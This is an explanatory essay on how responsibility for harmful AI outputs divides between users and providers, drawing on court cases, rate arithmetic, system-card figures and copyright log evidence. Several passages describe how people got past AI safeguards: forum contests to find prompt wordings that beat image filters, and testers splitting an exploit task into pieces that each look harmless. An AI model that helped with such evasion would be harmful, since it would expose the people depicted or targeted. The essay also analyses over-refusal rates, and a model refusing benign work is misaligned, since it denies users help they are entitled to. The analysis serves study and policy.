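# Who Is Responsible for Harmful AI Outputs: The User Who Prompts or the Company That Deploys

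## Who are the parties, and what does each of them control?

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many unrelated tasks, lawful and unlawful. A chatbot that drafts a letter to a landlord can also write a libel, and an image generator that makes birthday cards can also make a fake nude of a stranger. At least two parties contribute to every such output. The *user* is the person or business that writes the prompts, which are the instructions given to the model. The *provider* is the company that offers the model to users. When an output hurts someone, the user tends to blame the company that built the model, and the company tends to blame the user who asked for the output. Courts, regulators and companies have argued for several years over how to divide the responsibility. Legislatures have written few rules on the question, so the arguments rely largely on analogies with older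 technologies and ordinary accident law.

### Three cases

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, as Smith (2025) reported in *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him*. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer gave the correct home town and the correct number and sex of his children, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025) by noyb, the data-protection group that filed a complaint for him with the Norwegian regulator. It is still unclear how ChatGPT produced the answer, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. This is an example of *unrequested harm*, a harmful output to a prompt that did not ask for it.

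On New Year's Eve 2025, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself in a red dress on the social network X. The next day she noticed other users asking Grok, the chatbot built into X, to strip her down to a bikini. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026), she assumed that Grok would not comply, but a typed line was enough, and the nearly naked pictures spread across the platform. When she protested on X, copycats asked for more explicit ones. The harm in this case was *requested*, because the prompts plainly asked for it.

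In January 2024, fake pornographic images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced them to the internet forum 4chan, where users had spent weeks in daily competitions to find wordings that got past the filters on popular image generators, including Microsoft's Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E (Bloomberg Law, *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*, 2024). This is an example of *evasion*, a user's repeated or disguised attempts to obtain what the model has refused or what its makers built it to refuse.

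The two sides of a dispute can describe the same conversations differently, one as a user evading safeguards and the other as a product failing. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They blame the company for releasing its GPT-4o model despite concerns about flattery and safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. OpenAI replied that Raine had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around its warnings, and that ChatGPT had pointed him to support resources more than 100 times.

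### From training data to finished picture

"Provider" sometimes covers two companies, the *developer* that trains the model and the *deployer* that runs the service people use. Often one company does both, but *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" both for a firm that develops a system and for one that has a system developed and markets it under its own name. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the two roles. The distinction matters whenever the two firms could have prevented different things.

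Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, divide the process of producing AI output into eight stages: creative works, data, training datasets, model training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), deployment, generation and alignment (adjusting the system to better meet the needs of its users and makers). Companies make choices at nearly all of these stages, while most users directly see only generation.

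Grok's developer, xAI, chose the images the model learned from long before anyone asked it to put Yukari in a bikini. Dani Pinter of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation told Reuters that the company had failed to remove abusive images from that material. A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, both before and after launch.

The deployer then builds a service around the model. It typically writes a *system prompt*, hidden instructions that precede every conversation, so the model receives the company's words along with the user's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions should apply in a given situation. It also includes a promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in OpenAI's own products, which implies that the company controls those messages. A deployer can also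 add filters that check requests and generated pictures, limit features, or suspend accounts. *Safeguards* are anything the provider does to prevent harmful outputs, including all these measures and the developer's training.

Features and marketing can have the opposite effect. Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that Grok's image tool had a "spicy mode" for adult content, that Musk pitched the chatbot as edgier than its rivals, and that its pictures were publicly visible. With most image tools, the user receives a file and decides whether to publish it, but Grok posted its answers publicly on X, so the deployer had already made that decision through its design.

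The user supplies the prompt and the photograph, and knows who the woman is, whether she agreed, and what the picture is for, which the company may not. The same prompt typed under the user's own holiday photo is harmless. But X was better placed than most services to tell the difference, because its records covered both the account that posted the picture and the accounts that asked Grok to alter it.

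| Party | What it can change | What it is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, what the model learns to refuse, whether to release the model for download | Results of its own tests, the kinds of failure that recur |
| Deployer | System prompt, filters, features, marketing, access to accounts | Prompts and outputs across all users, account histories, complaints and warnings |
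| User | Wording, uploaded photographs, number of attempts, use of the output | Who is in the photograph, whether that person agreed, the purpose |

Holmen could have changed almost nothing, because his question was neutral and no better wording was available to him. OpenAI updated ChatGPT to search the internet when someone asks about a person, and the murder story stopped appearing, though noyb warns that the false data may remain inside the system. In the Swift case, Microsoft tightened Designer after press reports, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. A spokesperson told the outlet that users who repeatedly tried to break the company's rules might lose access. Both fixes show that the provider was able to act. They are weaker evidence that it should have acted earlier, because a gap is much easier to find after hundreds of people have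 publicized it.

### Hosted services and released models

Those controls mostly depend on the request passing through the company's computers. On a *hosted* service it does, so the provider can log the request and, if it recognises misuse, refuse it or act against the account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a threat report from February 2026, describes an account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. According to the report, the model refused to help the user plan a covert influence operation against the Japanese prime minister, but it did edit the same person's status reports on similar operations. From that activity OpenAI learned of a much larger campaign, and it banned the account.

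A provider that hosts a model also holds the evidence. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million chat logs and accepted OpenAI's own tool for removing personal details from them. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI therefore both possessed the evidence and sanitised it.

Other developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a suitable computer can then run a copy. In writing about the Swift images, the Columbia Journalism Review noted how easy it was to download a model from a site called Civitai and make pornographic pictures of celebrities on a home PC. Before release, the developer of such a model controls the training data, the built-in refusals, the licence, and whether to publish at all. After release, it receives no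 prompts and cannot filter requests, suspend users or recall copies, and someone else can retrain the model to remove its refusals. If another firm puts the downloaded model behind a website, that firm becomes the deployer and gains the powers that go with hosting. When the model runs on a home PC, only the user has those powers, and the outputs go uncounted.

### The legal vocabulary

*Direct liability* is legal responsibility for one's own wrongful act. *Contributory liability* is responsibility for one's part in someone else's wrongful act, so it requires a wrongdoer other than the defendant. The three cases differ in whether there is one. The people who typed requests under Yukari's photograph may be such wrongdoers. Holmen asked a question about himself and wronged no one, so if OpenAI is liable to him at all, it is directly liable. On copyright more generally, Lee and colleagues point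 out that whether a system's creator is liable for others' infringement can depend on users' prompts.

*Intent* means aiming at the result. Companies seldom announce that aim, so plaintiffs have to infer it. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's Bard chatbot produced false accusations of sexual assault and, citing the chatbot itself, that Google deliberately engineered it to be biased against him. Claims Journal (2026) reports that a Delaware judge nonetheless let the defamation case proceed in July 2026, declining to dismiss the theory before the parties had exchanged evidence.

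*Knowledge* is a lesser degree of fault than intent. Every provider knows that some users will misuse its model, but that is different from knowing that a particular user is doing so. A California woman who sued OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend's stalking alleges that the company had this more specific knowledge. According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*, she says that OpenAI received at least three warnings, that its own safety system flagged and blocked his account, and that an employee restored it. If she proves these allegations, OpenAI can hardly say that it didn't know whom it was serving.

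*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care. In American law, the injured person must generally show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the harm would not have happened without the breach, that the breach and the harm were closely enough linked (which often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable), and that there was real damage. A false and damaging output is therefore not enough by itself. ChatGPT generated a false claim for a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled from a gun-rights foundation, but a Georgia judge dismissed his defamation suit in May 2025. The ABA Journal reported that the judge found neither negligence nor "actual malice", the American term for publishing a falsehood knowingly or recklessly.

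Under *strict liability*, the maker of a defective product pays for the injury the defect caused, however careful the maker was. Nguyen and colleagues quote a 1944 California opinion that justifies this on the grounds that a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost over all its customers. They report that the EU applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, and that no American jurisdiction has enacted such a rule for AI. American plaintiffs try general product law instead. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the Raine family pleaded both strict products liability and negligence, and alleged that OpenAI used blocking technology on requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm.

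Finding one party liable does not release the other from liability. Nguyen and colleagues imagine an injury worth $100,000 for which a jury holds the victim 1% at fault, defendant A 1% and defendant B 98%. If each defendant owes only its own share, A pays $1,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim may collect the full $99,000 from A alone, though not twice, and many American states apply this rule only to defendants above some threshold of fault. If A is a rich provider and B is an anonymous user with no money, the victim gets $1,000 under the first rule and $99,000 under the second.

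### Liability, blame and prevention

A court's decision about who must pay need not match anyone's view of who behaved badly. For example, an AI system cannot be a defendant, but people still blame it. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of accidental harm by AI, 69 of the 190 whose answers passed the checks assigned some fault to the system itself. The researchers then asked everyone to divide the fault again without blaming the system. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed it, part of its share went to the user or the victim rather than the deployer. Much of this shift occurs because removing one party and scaling up the others raises everybody's percentage. After allowing for that, the shift remains in 26 of 95 judgements. The effect is modest, the study is small, and the cases did not involve deliberate abuse, but the result suggests that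 blaming the AI can leave the injured person worse off.

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, hold that developers, institutions, users and society share moral responsibility according to how much each influences the output. They add that sharing responsibility neither dilutes it nor makes the shares equal. This seems right, though it is hard to apply when the parties' influence is in dispute. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points to a further difficulty: people who treat a chatbot as a collaborator start deferring to its "judgements", and it becomes less clear whose decision the result was.

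The standard economic analysis of accidents, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI, puts liability on the party that can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. Where several parties can each reduce it, exempting one gives that party less reason to take precautions. The man who typed the request about Yukari could have prevented the picture by not asking for it, and most people would blame him first. But one filter at the provider acts on thousands of users' requests, which is more practical than relying on each user to behave. Providers' contracts reflect little of this reasoning, since every service examined in *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) made users liable for outputs and accepted no liability itself.

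This division of control leads to two disputes. The first is over the *rate of harmful outputs*, meaning harmful outputs divided by all outputs or by some other stated total. The rate depends on what users asked for as well as on how often the safeguards failed, so a high rate does not clearly show who is at fault, though lawyers and campaigners often cite it as proof. The second is over how existing law applies. The best-known American tests for makers of tools that other people misuse come from copyright cases about video recorders and file-sharing software, and the Supreme Court returned to them in 2026 in Cox v. Sony, a case about an internet provider. Unlike a video recorder, which copies whatever is on the television, a hosted model composes the output itself and can decline the request, and courts have yet to work out how much of the old reasoning still applies.

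## What can a high rate of harmful outputs show?

Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's outputs turn out to be harmful. To separate the users' part in that figure from the provider's, sort the requests that the service receives into kinds: ordinary requests, plainly harmful ones and evasive ones. For each kind k, let q(k) be its share of all requests, and let h(k) be its failure rate, the share of requests of that kind that end in a harmful output. The q's together are the request mix. If each request yields one output, the rate of harmful outputs, R, is

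R = Σ q(k) × h(k)

where Σ means adding up over all the kinds.

The request mix depends mostly on users, while the failure rates depend mostly on the provider, whose safeguards set them. But a user who rewords a request ten times may get through safeguards that stop other users. Treating evasive requests as a separate kind solves much of this problem, because persistent users then raise q(evasive) without changing the failure rate on plain requests. The provider also influences the request mix, and that influence is harder to separate out.

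### Three services with the same rate

Here are three invented services. Evasive requests count as harmful ones, to keep the sums short.

| Service | Harmful share of requests | Failure rate on harmful requests | Failure rate on ordinary requests | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 54% | 4% | 5% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| C | 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% |

Of every 10,000 requests to service A, 9,800 are ordinary, and the model answers 392 of them with something harmful, such as an invented crime or a dangerous dose. It also goes along with 108 of the 200 harmful requests. So 78% of the harmful outputs are unrequested, and better-behaved users would not have prevented them. This is about the strongest evidence against a provider that a rate can give, but it does not establish legal liability. Mark Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI because he did not show negligence, even though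 the output about him was false. A plaintiff would also want to know whether a careful provider could have reduced the 4% rate of harmful answers to ordinary requests.

Service B refuses nine in ten harmful requests and never produces harmful output unasked. Its rate is high because half of its requests are harmful, and the people sending them are clearly to blame. Whether the provider shares the blame depends on facts outside the formula. It may not if members of an internet forum flooded an ordinary chatbot with harmful requests for a week. But if the provider knew for a year that half its traffic was abusive and kept the same filter, its 90% refusal rate is a poor excuse.

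Service C has fairly well-behaved users and no working safeguards. The provider can truthfully say that users asked for every harmful output. But with service B's safeguards, C's rate would be 0.5%. The users are at fault for all of the harm in the sense that they asked for it, but if such safeguards were available at a reasonable cost, the provider is also at fault for nine-tenths of it in the sense that it could have prevented that share.

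R alone isn't enough to tell these services apart, because the formula has three unknowns here and R supplies only one equation. A rate of 5% does mean that either at least 5% of requests asked for harm or the model did some harm unasked. If only 2% of requests in the logs were harmful, then even if the model complied with all of them, at least 3 of the 5 percentage points must be unrequested harm. (In service A the true figure is 3.92, because the model refused nearly half of the harmful requests.) A plaintiff with a trustworthy count of harmful requests can therefore prove, without seeing how the safeguards work, that a model produces harmful outputs for people who didn't ask for them. Getting that count is hard because the prompt alone may not reveal whether a request is harmful, as with the requests about Julie Yukari's photograph.

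### Why the blame has no unique split

At a fourth service, 5% of requests are harmful and the model fails to refuse 10% of them, so its rate of harmful outputs is 0.5%. Raising the failure rate to 100% gives service C, while raising the harmful share of requests to 50% instead gives service B. Either change increases the rate of harmful outputs to 5%, and both together increase it to 50%.

The rate has risen by 49.5 points. The provider's change alone would have added 4.5 points, and the users' change alone would have added another 4.5. The remaining 40.5 points required both changes. In 10,000 requests, that is 4,050 harmful outputs, each answering a request that users would not have sent under the old request mix and that the old safeguards would have refused.

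The "but for" test in negligence law compares what happened with what would have happened without each party's conduct. Without the users' change, the rate would have been 5%, so that change accounts for 45 points. The same is true of the provider's change. The two figures add up to 90 points, though the rate rose by only 49.5. Courts can accept this because two people can each be a necessary cause of one injury, but dividing responsibility into shares that add up to 100% requires a further rule.

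A natural approach is to split the 40.5 points equally, which makes each side responsible for 24.75 points in total. The Shapley value from game theory gives the same figure. It considers the two changes in both possible orders, assigns each party the amount its change adds in each order, and averages the results. The arithmetic is correct, but a court or a regulator might reject several of the assumptions behind it.

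A high rate of harmful outputs doesn't show the order of events, which affects how people assign responsibility. If a provider removes its filter while it is already receiving many abusive requests, it knows that harmful outputs will increase, and most people would hold it responsible for nearly all of the increase. If the filter had been missing for years without much trouble and many abusive users then arrived, most people would look more closely at the users' role.

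An equal split also depends on the baseline. The 10% failure rate represented normal care. Suppose a competent provider would fail on only 1% of harmful requests. The starting rate is then 0.05%, and the same calculation attributes 27.2 percentage points of the increase to the provider and 22.7 to the users. Everyone's conduct is the same in both calculations. The split changes because the assumed standard of care does, and the parties usually disagree about that standard.

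The split also assumes that the two changes were separate decisions. If people came because they had heard that the model refused nothing, the provider caused part of the change attributed to users. The split treats each party's contribution to a number as its share of the blame, which ignores what each party knew and how easily each could have acted. An equal division may be a sensible default when none of this is known, but it is a convention for dividing a remainder, and the formula does not favor it over other divisions.

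### How a rate misleads

A rate depends on what it is a share of. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June post that launched the two models, reports that the company's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. If a typical session held twenty requests, and the safeguards fired once in 5% of sessions, they would fire on 0.25% of requests. Testers who gave Fable 5 specialised questions got much higher figures. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, found that it refused about 35% of its tasks. These figures can all be right because most sessions never involve biology or hacking. Anyone who counts copied passages in the ChatGPT and Copilot logs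 from the copyright cases must likewise choose whether to measure them against all conversations or only those that touch on the plaintiffs' work.

The definition of failure can also vary. When Fable 5's safeguards block a question, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure.

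Repeated attempts cause a different distortion. If each attempt succeeds with probability h, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − h)^n. If h is 5%, twenty attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one harmful output. A campaigner who tries twenty times and publishes the one success has shown that the safeguard can fail, but not that it fails often. A provider that quotes only the 5% leaves out how likely a persistent abuser is to succeed. Real attempts are seldom independent, because people learn from each refusal.

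A test of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, shows how hard it can be to count harmful outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document published with the models, describes how an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to get working attacks on known software flaws. The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged one to be permitted repair work. In the other ten, the testers had hidden their overall aim by splitting the task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Six of those ten sessions produced no working attack, and the other four produced one only with a second, weaker model doing the critical part.

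Four sessions against 6,500 requests is a tiny rate. If each output is counted separately, the rate may even be zero, because Anthropic's policy allowed the individual requests. The harm came from their combination, which a rate of harmful outputs doesn't measure. The rate is also weak evidence of fault, because the testers supplied the plan and the second model supplied the weapon.

A failure rate on test prompts can also be mistaken for the rate of harmful outputs in real use. For the same system card, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and found that 94.67% of the responses did not help with the harm when the model ran without a system prompt. Every request was harmful, so q(harmful) was 100% and R, the remaining 5.33%, is the failure rate on harmful requests. If 1% of real requests were harmful, they would add about 0.05 percentage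 points to the real rate of harmful outputs. The real failure rate on harmful requests should be lower than in the test, because Anthropic left out the real-time monitoring it uses in production, but determined evaders would push it up.

The 5.33% rate also counts failures of very different severity equally. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Opus 5, came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name a dose for an injection and then described how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly, so the answer counted as a failure, as did many answers that discouraged drug use. A workable recipe for a poison would also have counted as one failure. A better measure would multiply each term of the formula by the severity of the harm, but the parties would then disagree about the weights. Anthropic does something similar when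 it ranks jailbreaks (techniques for getting around safeguards) by how much they add to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks they work on, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily someone could find them.

Severity and scale can also make a low rate misleading. At a billion outputs, a rate of 0.01% means 100,000 harmful ones.

Providers partly shape the mix of requests they receive, and overlooking this is the pitfall that matters most for fault. Grok's "spicy mode" and its marketing as the edgier chatbot gave people who wanted sexual images a reason to choose it, so a provider in xAI's position cannot treat the resulting requests as beyond its influence. Lax enforcement has a similar effect over time, because abusers stay on services that don't suspend them. Providers can also shift the mix towards harmless requests. Anthropic sells one underlying model as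 Fable, which has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is available to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) keeps that arrangement. Vetting lowers the harmful share of requests, which lets the company accept a higher failure rate on those that remain.

### Comparisons that hold the requests fixed

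Rates of harmful outputs are much more informative when two of them are measured on the same mix of requests. Any difference between them must then come from how often the AI fails on each kind of request, which is mostly the provider's responsibility.

One such comparison follows the same users before and after a change in safeguards. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The people asking about biology had presumably not changed much, and the number of blocks fell because the company moved a threshold. The figure does not measure how many more harmful requests now get an answer, so a court would want that count as well.

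Before-and-after comparisons of a safeguard are misleading when the users change too. Some leave when the model starts refusing them, others learn new wordings, and a scandal that prompts a new filter also attracts people curious to test it. A provider can avoid most of this problem by turning the safeguard on for a random half of its accounts, so that both halves are exposed to the same news. Without such a trial, comparing short periods just before and after the change is better than comparing long ones.

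The other useful comparison puts the same requests to several models. Anthropic did this with its own models. It took a sample of users' cybersecurity conversations with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and ran those through the safeguards of newer models. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. An expert witness could do the same with disclosed logs and rival companies' models. If three competing models on sale at the time would have refused nearly all the requests that the defendant's model answered, the defendant can hardly argue that nobody knew how to prevent those answers.

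When a user was trying to evade safeguards, replaying the transcript on rival models makes those models look safer than they are. These users adapt each request to the last refusal, so a transcript that got past one model's safeguards is a poor guide to what the same person would have got out of another with more effort. And if every company in the market is lax, matching its rivals is weak evidence that a company took reasonable care.

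### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A provider could bring its failure rate on harmful requests to zero by refusing everything. Anthropic's system cards therefore also report the over-refusal rate, the share of benign requests on sensitive subjects that the model declines. The benign test covers the same 16 policy areas and seven languages as the harmful one. The next table gives the results from the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, with the harmless-response rates converted to failure rates. "Bare model" means access through Anthropic's programming interface with no system prompt, and "claude.ai" means the model with the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service.

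| Model | Harmful requests, failure rate: bare model | Harmful requests, failure rate: claude.ai | Benign requests refused: bare model | Benign requests refused: claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | not offered | 0.03% | not offered |

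Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 is the worst of the five models at handling harmful requests. On claude.ai, it is practically level with the best. The model and the kinds of request are the same in both columns, and the system prompt cut the failure rate by a factor of eleven. A business that builds a chatbot on the bare model without comparable instructions may therefore have a much higher failure rate than the developer's own service. Anthropic had reported that the safety instructions also helped Opus 5 in longer conversations.

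The instructions also increase over-refusal in every model that has figures for both settings. At Fable 5.1's rates and with service A's request mix, the system prompt would prevent about ten harmful answers to harmful requests and cause about 33 needless refusals of ordinary ones in every 10,000 requests. This estimate of needless refusals is too high, because most ordinary requests are much less sensitive than the ones in the test. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the harms, so a provider can reasonably make different choices for drug questions and weapons questions.

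Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, shows the same tension when the model does security work as an agent, taking actions on a computer. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious ones least often. Anthropic ran these tests without its production safeguards, so the results reflect the model's behavior more than that of the deployed service.

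Besides single requests, which are easier for a model to handle, Anthropic tests whole conversations in which another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers towards something harmful, following a script by the company's policy experts. In its new test of covert influence campaigns, the simulated user may ask for help debugging code or sorting posts before the deceptive purpose emerges, and partial help towards the harm counts as a failure. Such conversations come closer than single requests to measuring the failure rate on evasive requests. The company warns against comparing scores from different risk areas, because each area is graded differently.

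The over-refusal column counts people whom the model turned away without good reason, which is different from the failure rate on ordinary requests in the formula. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, for example, asked an ordinary question and got a harmful answer. A provider could score perfectly on both columns of the table and still run service A. The closest test to Holmen's case in the Fable 5.1 card is a separate one of factual questions, where the model declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and so gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

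All these figures come from the company that sells the models. It also wrote the questions and chose the graders, which is a reason for outsiders to repeat the tests. The figures still have some value, because the least flattering comparison in the table is for the company's newest model at the time.

### The blameless user

Requests can be sorted into ordinary and harmful only if someone can tell which is which, and in copyright cases the prompt is often not enough to tell. A person who asks for rhyming advice about growing up may get original verse or a page of Dr. Seuss, and may not recognise the page. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) defines mathematically when a user is not to blame for the copying.

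The idea comes from reverse engineering. A company that wants to build a compatible product may give its engineers a description of what the original does but keep the original itself away from them, so that anything they produce that resembles it is their own independent work. Lawyers call this a clean room. Cohen applies the idea to the user by asking what the same user would produce on the same task if the model were retrained without a copyrighted work and everything derived from it. The user is "β-blameless" if the chance of still producing something substantially similar to the work is at most a small number β, whichever work is chosen, and the same limit holds for works that were never in the training data.

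A user who types "print the following" and pastes in a poem fails the test, because a model that had never seen the poem would print it too. Someone who owns a copy of *Green Eggs and Ham* and asks for help with a children's story can pass if she takes care not to imitate the book. Owning it does not count against her, because the test depends on what she would have produced with a model that had never seen it.

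At the other extreme is a model that Cohen calls *tainted*, from which one fixed way of prompting, using only a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect, brings out copyrighted works whatever the training data contained. A user following a fixed procedure cannot know the contents of every possible dataset, so the copying cannot be the user's fault. Cohen proves that a model can be tainted and still satisfy "near access-freeness", a standard for copyright safety that Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in 2023. That standard limits how far the answer to one prompt can depart from what a model trained without the work would give. A user can still send thousands of prompts, get a little of the training data from each answer, and rebuild the entire training set.

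Cohen also shows when a provider can guarantee blameless users a limit on their chance of copying. The training must be *differentially private*, which means that adding or removing any single item changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for exceptions. The dataset must also be "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. If the data contain N copyrighted works or their derivatives, and the allowance is negligible, the user's real chance of copying something is at most about e^ε × N × β.

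With ε at 5 and N at 200,000, the multiplier is about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk would need a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A famous novelist who wants the risk down to one in a billion would need about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. (Cohen's own figures, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, are looser than the formula gives.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve around 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. If so, the guarantee would be strong enough for the most careful toast-writers but not for novelists, though Cohen thinks that the factor N is far too pessimistic and that further assumptions could shrink it.

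The test faces serious practical obstacles. Cohen calls it hopeless to assemble a golden dataset big enough to train a large model from scratch, and thinks a few tens of thousands of items, enough for fine-tuning, would be feasible but expensive. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a given user is blameless, because nobody can rerun the user's work in the imaginary clean room. Even in theory, the test may find both the provider and the user at fault, or neither if someone careful was unlucky, because the provider is culpable if the data were not golden and the user is culpable if they were not blameless.

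Another objection is legal. Copyright law generally holds the copier liable regardless of fault, so a blameless user may still have to pay. Cohen accepts this and argues about where liability ought to fall, on the ground that punishing people for copying they could not have detected does nothing to prevent it. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann had earlier objected to near access-freeness because a copier has no defence just because the same copying would have happened by another route. Their objection applies to any defence based on an imagined alternative.

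Under Cohen's practical proposal, the provider would pay for infringement if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts for each side could examine the data and testify, so nobody would have to reconstruct what the user was thinking. Many services already promise to cover their customers' copyright losses, but they set conditions on the user's conduct. OpenAI's promise, for instance, excludes outputs that the customer modified or combined with other companies' products. Deciding whether an exclusion applies could take a forensic inquiry into how the person made the work.

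The clean room does not work well outside copyright. The murders in ChatGPT's story about Holmen never happened, so there was no original work to remove, and the photograph of Julie Yukari reached Grok through X. But it is still useful to compare an output with what the same person would have got by typing the same words into a different model. For most harms, that should be a competently safeguarded model rather than one that never saw a certain book. Such models exist, and anyone who has the logs can run the prompts on them.

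## What do the logs in the copyright cases show?

Outsiders seldom see a provider's logs, but a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to give about 108 million records of ChatGPT conversations to the lawyers and experts in the copyright litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs are news publishers, led by The New York Times, and a group of authors that includes John Grisham and George R.R. Martin. The harmful output in these cases is a passage copied from one of their articles or books.

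### How the dispute became one about rates

The Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and attached Exhibit J, which listed one hundred articles that it said ChatGPT had memorised, with near-verbatim excerpts. OpenAI responded publicly within two weeks, calling such copying a "rare bug" and suggesting that the Times had "intentionally manipulated prompts" and picked its examples from many attempts (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of 'not telling the full story'*).

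Both replies depend on how many prompts the Times's consultant typed, a total that the exhibit left out and nobody outside the Times knew. A hundred examples from 150 prompts would be a failure rate of two in three, while a hundred from 100,000 would be one in a thousand.

Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, tested 99 of the Exhibit J articles and 100 arbitrary Times articles on several companies' models. They could not reproduce the near-exact extracts of about 2,000 characters that the Times had described, perhaps because OpenAI had changed its models or because the complaint omitted some detail of the method. But the models had memorized the exhibit's articles better than the arbitrary ones. In the simplest test on GPT-4, the longest exact match averaged 65 characters (roughly eleven words) for the exhibit's articles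 and 33 characters (roughly six words) for the others. So the examples were unusual, as OpenAI had said. That is a weak defence to a copyright claim, since a plaintiff may choose to sue over the works that the defendant copied most, but it means that Exhibit J doesn't show how often ChatGPT copies.

To find that out, the publishers asked for the logs. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to delete. The Times initially wanted 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million. OpenAI fought that order on privacy grounds and lost in January 2026, as Berg (2026) reported in *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*. In March,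 Wang added 88 million logs from before OpenAI installed a filter to block copied books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

### Copies in ordinary conversations

On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. The log figures below, including those the plaintiffs' experts produced, come from the two companies' briefs. The publishers have not yet argued this part of their case against OpenAI. According to PPC Land, they say it will not be ready to decide until the court rules on their complaint about withheld evidence.

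| Who searched | For what | Where | Copies found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Publishers' articles | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 | 0.00012% |
| OpenAI's expert | Authors' books | The same 20 million | 14 | 0.00007% |
| The authors | Authors' books | 108 million ChatGPT conversations | 31 | 0.00003% |
| The authors' expert | Authors' books | 8.2 million Copilot conversations | 24 | 0.00029% |

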